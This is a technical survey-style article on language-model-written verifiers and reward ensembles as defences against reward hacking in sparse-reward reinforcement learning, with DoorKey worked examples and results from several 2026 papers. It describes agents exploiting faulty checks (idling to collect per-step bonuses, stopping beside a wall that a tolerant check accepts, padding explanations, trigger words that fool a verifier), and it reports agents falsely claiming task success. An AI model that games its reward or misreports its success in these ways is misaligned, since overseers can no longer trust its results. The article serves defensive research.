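# Verifiers and reward ensembles written by language models, as a defence against reward hacking in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

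## Sparse rewards, proxy rewards and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. The designer has to define a reward that represents the task. In many control tasks, the agent receives the obvious reward only once, when it completes the task, which an untrained agent almost never does. Designers therefore add a proxy reward that is easier to earn along the way, but the agent may learn to earn it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

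Large language models, which can write working program code, offer two possible defences against reward hacking. A model can write a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an attempt at the task has succeeded. It can also write a reward ensemble, a set of several reward functions whose scores the designer combines into one training signal.

### How an agent learns from reward

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π, assigns a probability to every action in every state. One attempt at the task, from the starting state until success or a time limit, is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

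G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy's value J(π) is its average return, and training searches for a policy with a high value. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same terms for training language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, where the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is one complete response.

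Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than a learned estimate predicted and less likely if they turned out worse. It clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time.

A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes the usual case as one reward for entering the goal state and a constant for every other step, typically 1 and 0. An algorithm like PPO learns from differences between returns, so if every episode in a batch returns zero, the update carries no information about which actions are better for the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that in a task with several stages, an agent exploring at random may never reach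 the final reward within a feasible training budget. After decades of work on the problem, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

### A running example: DoorKey

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds used as test tasks. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes its DoorKey-8×8 task as two rooms, separated by a wall, that together form a six-by-six square of cells. The agent has to find a key, pick it up, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square. In the standard version, it sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells, mostly in front of it. It receives three numbers for each cell, which encode the object's type, colour and state (open, closed or locked for a door). The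 agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object and toggle an object, which is how it opens the door. Two other actions, drop and done, have no use in this task.

The official documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the reward for success as

r = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and the reward for failure as 0. The key and the door earn nothing by themselves. For the 8×8 grid the step limit is 640, according to *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), which works out two cases: a direct route of 18 steps earns 0.9747 and a detour of 28 steps earns 0.9606. The limit fits a rule of ten times the square of the grid's side, and so do the 360 steps that *StructRL* (2026) reports for the 6×6 version. An agent that blunders onto the goal at the very last step still earns 0.1.

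Discounting shrinks the value of late successes much further. With γ = 0.99, which Wang and colleagues use in their grid worlds, the 18-step solution has a discounted value of about 0.82 from the starting state. A success at step 600 gives a reward of 0.16, but its discounted value from the starting state is less than 0.0004. An untrained agent that reaches the goal will often reach it late, so picking up the key, the early action that made the success possible, receives very little credit.

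### Dense rewards and the potential-based form

A dense reward, or shaping reward, is given at many steps to guide the agent towards the goal. In DoorKey, the agent might receive one for taking the key, for opening the door and for each cell it then moves towards the goal.

Such added rewards can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward followed by a step back now earns a net 1 point, so a bicycle that keeps going round in circles outscores one that arrives. This happened in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away from it. The agent rode circles of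 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The optimal policy then stays the same. On the bicycle, a step forward earns 3 and a step back costs 3, so a loop earns nothing extra. The general proof rests on a cancellation. Over an episode that runs through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

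[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The agent does not choose its starting state, so if the final state has potential zero, the agent cannot change the total shaping reward. Klassen reaches the same result by considering individual actions. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. This holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a suboptimal policy score best.

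Implementation mistakes can easily break the guarantee. Müller and Kudenko stress that the potential must be zero in every terminal state, including the state where a time limit ends the episode. Otherwise the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the total reward, and the agent can gain by choosing where its episode ends.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the only reward is at the goal and terminal potentials are zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. The shaping bonuses can still guide the agent from one step to the next. The paper's own method allows nonzero terminal potentials so that the agent keeps a lasting incentive to move towards the goal. A second learner trains on the unshaped reward from the same experience and recovers the original optimum.

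The theorem also does not guarantee that learning will be fast. Because of the discount, a positive potential can even penalise progress. Müller and Kudenko show that the bonus is negative whenever the potential rises by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 0.5, any improvement smaller than about 0.005 earns a negative bonus. The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, but knowing those values would mean the task was already solved.

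Most dense rewards do not use the potential-based form. Wang and colleagues describe a fixed bonus for a subgoal, such as 0.2 for picking up a key, as common practice, and they note that the rewards their language model wrote are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Even a one-time bonus may change which episodes score best. A bonus that repeats at every step is more dangerous, because it can make a long episode score higher than one that completes the task.

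### When the proxy and the true objective disagree

The true objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not any program measures it. The proxy reward is the computable reward the agent trains on instead. The best-known example of a mismatch between the two is from 2016, when a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions, with values J₁ and J₂, form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

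J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite order. If J₁ is the proxy reward and J₂ measures the true objective, a training run that moves from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but makes the policy worse at the true objective.

In DoorKey, for example, a designer might add 0.05 for every step on which the agent holds the key. A solver and an idler both take the key at step 8. The solver reaches the goal at step 18, while the idler turns on the spot until the time limit. With γ = 0.99, the proxy return is about 1.3 for the solver and 4.6 for the idler, whereas the environment's own reward is 0.82 for the solver and 0 for the idler. This pattern, in which small per-step rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing, is called reward flooding. The designer could instead put the same hint into potential form, with Φ = 0.5 while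 the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode. The idler then gains 0.495 on taking the key, loses 0.005 on every idle step and loses 0.5 at the end. After discounting, these bonuses sum to exactly zero.

A proxy can also go wrong by leaving something out. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that the owner values equally. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is harmless, because this proxy never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, however, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the latter.

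Few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Less trivial unhackable pairs exist when the set of policies is finite. Hackability means only that hacking is possible, so a hackable proxy may still train a good agent. Early success is weak evidence that it will, because the proxy reward and the true reward can rise together for some time before the true reward collapses and the proxy reward keeps rising.

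*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) finds the definition too restrictive to be useful. The paper instead requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This works well where training starts from competent behaviour, such as ordinary human driving or a language model that already answers sensibly. It suits sparse control less well, because an untrained DoorKey agent earns roughly zero and no trained agent can do worse than that. The agent that idles with its key would therefore not count as hacking. Sparse tasks need a wider definition, in which reward hacking is training that raises the proxy reward while performance on the true objective falls or fails to improve. The test of whether a proxy allows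 hacking is still whether it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

### What a language model can supply

A language model can write the code for a dense reward. In the set-up of Wang and colleagues, the model reads a description of the task in ordinary language and returns a Python function. At every training step, this function takes the observation, the action, the environment's own reward and facts such as where the agent is and what it carries, and returns a number. A small memory that lasts for one episode lets the function give a bonus only once.

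The model can instead write a verifier. An LLM-synthesised verifier is a program that a language model writes from a task description and the environment's interface, and it decides whether the agent has completed a task or subtask. For DoorKey, it might check whether the agent is on the green square or, for a subtask, whether it holds the key. Language model training uses similar checks, which Yang and colleagues call rule-based or verifiable rewards, where a program compares an answer with the known solution or runs unit tests on generated code. The mistake that matters most for reward hacking is the accepted error, a failed attempt that the verifier passes.

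A language model can also judge behaviour directly, without reward code, by scoring a record of an attempt or choosing the better of two. Yang and colleagues list this as LLM-as-Judge. A judge can assess qualities that are hard to express as a program. But every judgement requires a call to the model, and researchers can't read through a judge before training as they can a short Python program.

DoorKey is an easy case for any of these methods because the environment checks exactly whether the agent has reached the goal square, and researchers can compare every other reward with that check. Many tasks outside the laboratory have no such check, so someone has to write one, and any mistakes in it become part of the reward the agent is trained on.

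A correct verifier that rewards only task completion gives nothing to an agent that idles. But its reward is sparse, so it brings back the exploration problem that led designers to use dense rewards, and a verifier with a bug is just another proxy. A reward ensemble keeps the dense guidance. If one function has a flaw that the others lack, the agent gains less by exploiting it, and how much less depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the scores. This protection is weaker if the functions share flaws, which is a real possibility when one model wrote them all from the same task description. It is therefore an open question whether a verifier, an ensemble or both together give a more robust training signal than a single proxy reward, as measured by performance on the true objective.

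## Writing the verifier: from a task description to a success check

An LLM-written verifier for a control task is usually a short function that reads the simulator's state and returns true or false. The LLM writes it once, before training, and from then on the function alone determines which attempts earn the reward.

*SEES* (2026) describes a system that trains robots this way on simulated kitchen tasks. Its policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The system splits a long task, such as putting leftovers in the fridge, into short subtasks and finds the one the robot most often fails. It then trains the robot on that subtask, using a success check written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model.

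### From the task text to the reward

A script fills in a prompt template with the subtask's instruction, the names of its objects and fixtures, and the documentation for the simulator's query functions. These functions return facts about the scene, such as whether the gripper is holding a given object. The prompt does not use the benchmark's own success check. GPT-5.6 Sol then uses the prompt to write a Python function C(s), called a predicate, which returns true if the subtask is complete in state s. For a grasping subtask, the predicate calls the simulator's grasp query on the target object.

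The system confirms a success only after the predicate has held for three consecutive steps, because a condition can be true for an instant while an object is falling or rolling past. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a hand-written check that accepted a toppling stack of three blocks. Their repaired checks require success to last one second, which is considerably longer than three steps at the control rates common in robot simulators.

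Once the system has confirmed a success, it records it for the rest of the episode. Let Sₜ be 1 if the system has confirmed success by step t and 0 otherwise, with S₀ = 0. The reward is

rₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁.

The reward equals 1 at the step when success is confirmed and 0 at every other step, so an episode can earn at most 1. Without a record that success has already been confirmed, a robot could repeatedly open and close a cupboard and collect the reward each time. The limit on total reward also makes reward flooding impossible.

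A confirmed success also ends the training episode. *SEES* adds no dense reward, so the robot learns only if it sometimes succeeds by itself. To make such successes likely, *SEES* starts with a policy already trained on human demonstrations and begins each episode from a saved state just before the difficult subtask. It discards any saved state in which C(s) is already true, because the robot would otherwise earn the reward by doing nothing.

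### A verifier for DoorKey

In DoorKey, the task text is "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", as *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) records. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) pairs the same text with a single test, which is whether the agent is at the goal's location. This is enough because the locked door is the only way into the second room. A verifier built on this test could look like this:

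```
at the start of each episode:
    streak = 0
    confirmed = false

done(state):
    return state.agent_position == state.goal_position

after every step:
    if done(state):  streak = streak + 1
    else:            streak = 0

    if streak >= K and not confirmed:
        confirmed = true
        reward = 1
    else:
        reward = 0
```

K is the number of consecutive steps for which the test must hold. It has to be 1 here because DoorKey ends the episode as soon as the agent reaches the goal. If K were 3, the agent would never receive a reward. The flat reward of 1 omits the environment's bonus for speed, but discounting still favours short solutions.

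Now suppose the model writes the test with a tolerance:

```
done(state):
    return distance(state.agent_position, state.goal_position) <= 2
```

Tolerances are normal in checks for robots, whose positions never match a target exactly, but in DoorKey the wall between the rooms is only one cell thick. If the wall runs beside the goal, the agent can stand in the first room, opposite the goal and two cells away from it, and pass the check without touching the key. With γ = 0.99, a six-step shortcut has a discounted return of 0.95 from the starting state, compared with 0.84 for a genuine solution of 18 steps, so training favours the shortcut. The faulty function runs without crashing and accepts every genuine solution, so a designer who tests it only on successful attempts will not notice the problem.

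### Agreement with the official checks

RoboCasa365, the kitchen benchmark used in *SEES*, comes with hand-written success checks, so the generated checks can be compared with them directly. *SEES* ran a published robot policy, GR00T N1.5, 50 times on each of 18 short tasks and applied both checks to every state of the 900 rollouts (recorded attempts). The two checks returned the same result on 97.8% of states and the same final outcome in 95.9% of rollouts. On 13 of the 18 tasks, they agreed on every rollout.

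The average agreement of 95.9% leaves about 37 episodes in dispute, all in the other five tasks. The two checks therefore disagreed on roughly 15% of the 250 episodes in those tasks.

The paper does not list the disagreements, but its other figures indicate that almost all of them were successes that the generated checks missed. The generated checks had a recall of 96.4%, which, if it refers to individual states, means they accepted 96.4% of the states that the official checks counted as successes. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the matching figure for unsuccessful states, was 98.2%, so the generated checks must have rejected 2 × 98.2 − 96.4 = 100.0% of unsuccessful states, to within rounding. Missed successes slow learning, but they are less dangerous than accepted failures, which reward the agent for failing.

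Song and colleagues audited the official checks and found 17 defects that let failed attempts pass and one that rejected a valid attempt. In most cases, the check left out a condition that the instruction required. The generated check may therefore have been right in some of its apparent misses, and some of the agreement may come from both checks making the same mistake.

A more serious limitation is that all 900 rollouts came from a fixed policy that had never trained on the generated checks. Such a policy has no incentive to seek out states where the checks are wrong, so high agreement before training does not rule out reward hacking afterwards. For example, an agent that learned DoorKey from demonstrations goes for the key, unlocks the door and walks to the goal, and the faulty test would give the same result as the correct one on almost all of its episodes. An agent trained on the faulty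 test would learn to stop opposite the goal wherever the layout allowed it, and the two tests would give different results each time it did so.

The training results are some evidence that this did not happen on a large scale. After three rounds of training on generated checks, GR00T N1.5's success rate on the short tasks rose from 47.2% to 55.7% under the benchmark's standard evaluation, and that of a second policy, RLDX-1, rose from 66.4% to 70.3%. On long tasks that neither policy had trained on, GR00T N1.5 improved from 4.7% to 6.1% and RLDX-1 from 4.2% to 7.1%. If the policies had mainly learned to exploit faults in the generated checks, their scores on the standard evaluation should have stagnated or fallen, unless its checks had the same faults. But each round trained each group of related skills for only 40 steps, with a new batch of attempts at each step, and a longer run would have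 more opportunity to find an exploit.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, identifies three ways researchers validate a verifier. They measure how well it agrees with a fixed reference, how well the policy it trains performs, or how it behaves when someone searches for inputs that it scores wrongly. *SEES* provides the first two kinds of evidence for its generated checks, but only the third directly tests resistance to reward hacking.

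### One final check or several

A single final check leaves the reward sparse, so the alternative is to write a check for each subtask. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (*Code as Reward*, 2024) tried this early on with GPT-4. They showed it pictures of the starting state and the completed task, then asked it to infer the goal, list the subtasks and write a script for each subtask that checks from an image whether it is complete.

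For DoorKey, the scripts tested whether the key had disappeared from the image, whether the door had changed from a square to a narrow rectangle, and whether the agent was close to the goal. Taking the key and opening the door earned 0.5 each, and reaching the goal earned 1. The researchers joined the scripts by hand and added a memory so that the agent could earn each reward only once per episode and in the right order. PPO learned to solve DoorKey-8×8 within a million steps with these rewards, but not with the sparse reward alone.

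Venuto and colleagues used a script only if it reported success on both of two expert attempts and on fewer than 10% of 100 random ones. If a script failed this test, they asked GPT-4 to try again. One of GPT-4's first checks for picking up the key tested only whether the agent was near the key. This was true at some point in 43% of the random attempts, so the script failed, and GPT-4 eventually replaced it with the check for the key's disappearance. GPT-4 failed four times before it wrote the final check for the door.

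The researchers also describe a mistake their test would miss. If a script is meant to confirm that all red blocks are in a bowl but recognises only one of them, it still reports success on expert attempts and rarely does so on random ones. They suggest also requiring the final check to first succeed near the end of an expert attempt.

Using several checks makes learning easier, but each one adds a chance of error. The harm depends on which check is wrong. If the near-the-key check had been used in training, the agent could have earned 0.5 by walking up to the key. Solving the whole task would still have earned 2, so the best policy would still have been to solve it. An error in the final check is worse, because the agent can then earn the full reward without solving the task.

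Some tasks need more than one check because a predicate that uses only the current state cannot verify how the agent reached it. Song and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to shake a bottle. The official check passed as soon as the robot lifted the bottle 3 cm off the table, but confirming that the robot shook it requires a record of the bottle's movement. The verifier can store this record itself, or the designer can use a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which subtasks are complete.

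A third option is to score the whole trajectory against a formal specification. The robot verifiers that Wan and colleagues describe mostly use Signal Temporal Logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. The score is a margin instead of a yes or no, so it shows how close an attempt came to the boundary between success and failure. If the gripper has to close within 0.25 metres of the table, closing at 0.1 metres gives a positive margin and closing at 0.3 metres gives a negative one. The specification can still omit a requirement, just as a predicate can.

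### Code or a model's judgement

The designer could also skip the code and let a model judge each attempt directly. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) name tasks where this would help, such as building a castle or arranging boxes to resemble an elephant. It would be very hard to write a program that recognises such an elephant from the boxes' coordinates. But in preliminary tests they found the vision-language models of the time too inaccurate at detecting success, so they used generated code instead.

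The most detailed evidence against judges comes from software agents. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but has not. The main data set contains 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which language models handle requests such as changing a flight. A program compares the final state of the database with the required one, so the true outcome is known. The agent claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failures.

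Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged a sample of these conversations under five prompts. Advani measured how well they separated false successes from real ones by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.640, which corresponds to a selection error (the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two attempts) of 0.36. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help, with a best result of 0.632.

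The judges seem to have relied on how the agent described its own work. Three of them gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent confidently claimed completion than when it admitted failure. Even among failed conversations, the judges tended to give higher failure scores when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks, so the transcripts did contain usable information.

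Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.537 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps through code. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares false successes with failures the agent admitted, and a judge that correctly recognised both as failures would also score near 0.5.

These results only partly apply to control tasks. A robot does not write a confident closing message, and the judges read transcripts without being able to query the database. Several of the judges are also much older than the best models of late 2026. *SEES* includes a comparison closer to control. It gave Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight vision-language model, images from three cameras and asked whether the robot had completed the current subtask. Over 243 attempts, the model accepted 17.7% of the failures, while a small network trained to recognise completion from the policy's internal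 features accepted 3.3%. The test covered one judge and two long tasks, and the paper does not claim to show a general limitation of such models.

Calling a judge also takes time, about four seconds per call according to Advani. Judging each of the 640 steps of a failed DoorKey episode would therefore take about 43 minutes, though a single judgement at the end would still be practical in a small experiment. A generated program takes almost no time to run and gives the same answer every time.

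A judge can still be useful for checking the code. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes AnyTask, a system that generates robot tasks and their success checks, and compares the results of the checks with a vision-language model's judgements of the same attempts. A person can then review the attempts where the two differ.

### Simulator state or pixels

Verifier code that reads the simulator's state can use exact positions and contacts. It can also use information the agent lacks, because the verifier is needed only during training. In DoorKey, for example, the verifier can read the whole grid, not just the patch the agent sees.

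Checks on images don't need such access, but they have to recognise the objects first. The scripts in *Code as Reward* did this mainly by colour and shape. Venuto and colleagues made every key and door in MiniGrid yellow to suit the method, and report that shadows, overlapping objects and similar colours caused errors. In one robot task, a script merged all the blue blocks into one shape and miscalculated its centre, and the miscalculated position fell inside the target area in more than 10% of random attempts.

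Reading the state does not help if the check reads the wrong quantity. Song and colleagues examined a task in RoboTwin 2.0, another robot benchmark, in which the robot has to place an object on a stand. The check reported success if the object was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the gripper had received the command to open. When they sent this command while the robot was holding a computer mouse over the stand, the check passed on the next physics step, with the mouse still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand. A correct check would have tested whether the fingers were still pressing on the object.

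A physical robot has no simulator state to query, so a verifier has to infer success from cameras and other sensors. *SEES* proposes reconstructing the relevant part of a real scene in a simulator and training there with generated checks, but it does not yet test the complete process.

### Keeping the check apart from the training reward

In Faldor and colleagues' system, a language model invents tasks for a simulated robot and writes the code for each, including the reward and a separate `get_success` function. The robot trains on the reward. The system calls `get_success` only afterwards, to decide whether the robot has learned the task.

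For the task "run forward", the success check only needs to test whether the robot has passed a certain point. A useful reward also has to guide learning, for example by rewarding speed and rhythmic leg movements, and this extra complexity makes it easier to exploit. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is less vulnerable to reward hacking because it does not influence how the robot learns. If the robot finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, the check can still detect the failure.

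The success check can still depend on the reward function. In one of the published tasks, the robot must clear a building site by putting bricks, metal and wood into the right bins. The generated `get_success` tests whether every piece has been marked as placed and whether the robot is back near its starting point, but the reward function sets these marks. It counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the piece then touches the correct bin, which the code models as a solid block. The robot can therefore push a brick against the outside of the bin, and both the reward and the check will count it as placed. No robots were trained in the run that produced this task, so none could have exploited the fault.

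The check also influences learning indirectly. When a robot fails it, the system sends the task back to the language model, which may change the reward or simplify the environment before the next attempt. Repeating this until the check passes favours any version of the task on which the check is too lenient. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the success detector in 72.7% of cases, so it may sometimes have been too lenient.

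Once the check becomes the training reward, as in *SEES*, the designer loses the independent measurement. Training reinforces whatever makes the check return true, including behaviour that exploits its mistakes, so a rising pass rate no longer shows that the agent is getting better at the task. *SEES* could still measure real progress because RoboCasa365 supplied separate official checks. For a new task without any, the designer has to hold back a second check or inspect attempts by hand. The second check should come from a different source than the first. *When the World Is the Test Suite* warns that a model which writes both a task and its success check can build the same misreading into both, and two checks from one model carry a similar risk.

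## Testing the verifier before training

A verifier can be right 99% of the time and still give mostly false rewards if real successes are rare. Suppose an untrained agent runs 10,000 episodes and completes the task in 10 of them. The verifier accepts all 10 successes, but also 1% of the 9,990 failures, or about 100 episodes. The agent receives about 110 rewards, and 91% of them are false. If the verifier accepted only 0.01% of the failures, there would be about one false reward, or 9% of the total.

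This difference is hard to see from accuracy, which is 99% for the first verifier and 99.99% for the second. A program that rejected every attempt would be 99.9% accurate, higher than the first verifier, but an agent would learn nothing from it.

The false-positive rate is more useful. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing the verifiers of language models, defines it as the share of failures that a verifier accepts. For false rewards to stay in the minority, this rate has to be lower than the agent's success rate, which is 0.1% in the example. Rates that low are hard to measure. If a verifier rejects all n failures in a random sample, a designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take 30,000 failures. The 900 rollouts on which *SEES* compared its checks with the official ones could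 have shown a rate below about 0.3% at best. This bound also applies only to failures like those in the sample. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* cautions that a rate of zero on generated test cases does not mean zero for every possible attempt.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

The harm from false rewards depends on which failures receive them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors in language model training and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

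Let f be the false-positive rate and m the share of successes that the verifier misses. If errors strike at random, a failure earns f on average and a success earns 1 − m. The difference is

J = 1 − f − m,

a quantity known as Youden's J. In the example above, J is 0.99, so a success still pays far more on average than any kind of failure. The false rewards push the policy in arbitrary directions that tend to cancel out, and the main cost is slower learning. Language models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0% although the rewards for 40% of the questions were the wrong way round. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. A different model collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance varies.

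A verifier program's mistakes are rarely random. The faulty DoorKey check with a tolerance of two cells accepts a failure whenever the agent stands opposite the goal, on the wrong side of the wall. If all 100 accepted errors came from that spot, the agent would have 100 examples of a shortcut that earns the full reward and 10 of the real solution. Training would make the shortcut more common, which would raise the false-positive rate.

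Egashira and colleagues tested flawed verifiers in controlled arithmetic tasks, which Gupta and Joshi also describe. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training. Testing a verifier therefore requires looking for errors that an agent can find and trigger repeatedly, as well as estimating the average error rate.

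### Scoring attempts of known worth

One way to test a verifier before training is to write or stage attempts instead of sampling them, so that the designer knows their true worth in advance. These include complete attempts, partial ones, wrong ones, and correct ones padded with unwanted extras. The verifier scores them all, and the designer calculates two numbers.

The first measure, selection error, is an average over all pairs of attempts with different true worth. A pair counts as 1 if the verifier gives the worse attempt the higher score, ½ if it scores both the same and 0 otherwise. The second, the signed gap, is the average of the verifier's score minus the true worth. It is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one.

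As a small example, take a table with three red and three blue blocks and the instruction to put only the red blocks in a bowl. Let the true worth be the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of blocks in the bowl that are red) and recall R (the share of red blocks that are in the bowl) as 2PR/(P + R). Three candidate verifiers score four attempts:

| Blocks in the bowl | True worth | Share of red blocks in the bowl | Exactly the red blocks | Any block in the bowl |
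|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red (complete) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 red (partial) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 red, 3 blue (padded) | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 blue (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selection error | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Signed gap | | +0.05 | −0.37 | +0.38 |

Four attempts make six pairs. The verifier that measures the share of red blocks orders four pairs correctly. It ties the complete attempt with the padded one, which counts as ½, and scores the padded attempt above the partial one, which counts as 1. Its selection error is 1.5/6 = 0.25. The verifier that requires exactly the red blocks never scores a worse attempt above a better one, but it ties the three imperfect attempts with each other. Those three ties also add up to 1.5, so its selection error is also 0.25.

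The two verifiers have the same selection error but would train very different behaviour. A robot can earn the full reward from the first by sweeping everything into the bowl. The second rewards only the real task, although its reward is sparse. In this case, the sign of the gap distinguishes the two verifiers.

Both numbers depend on the attempts the designer thinks of. Without the padded attempt, the first verifier would have a selection error of 0 and a gap of −0.04, so it would look accurate and slightly cautious.

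If the true objective is all or nothing, as in DoorKey, selection error counts only pairs of one success and one failure. For a verifier that returns true or false, it equals (f + m)/2. In the opening example it is 0.005, even though 91% of the rewards are false. The designer should therefore report the false-positive rate separately for sparse tasks.

### Training against seven faulty verifiers

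Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested whether selection error and the sign of the gap predict what happens in training. They chose the task of explaining access decisions because a program can compute the true worth of every attempt. A list of rules allows or blocks a software agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and previous violations. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out the decision for every one.

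A language model sees the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would lose that guarantee. The program, an exact oracle, finds every minimal sufficient reason and then gives the explanation an F1 score. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. Excessive length and a wrong decision lower the score.

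The researchers then damaged this exact verifier in seven ways. After initial training on example explanations, their model, Qwen3-4B, had a true reward of 0.731 on rule lists it had not seen. From there, they trained it for 150 steps against one verifier at a time, while the exact program scored every explanation in the background. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

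| Verifier | What is wrong with it | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Has no precision term | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision, not the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
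| Noise, 15% | The same at 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same at 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | A model picks out the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues group the results into four outcomes. The model hacked the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations. The full set of features always determines the decision, so the sufficiency verifier gives full marks to an explanation that cites them all. In the first run, this verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and received 1.00 from the verifier and 0.55 from the exact program.

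The outcome-only verifier gave the model little to learn from. The training algorithm compares each explanation's score with the average for its group of eight and learns from the differences. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and scored 1, so there were no differences in 137 of the 150 steps. In a sparse control task, the same algorithm would learn nothing whenever all eight episodes failed.

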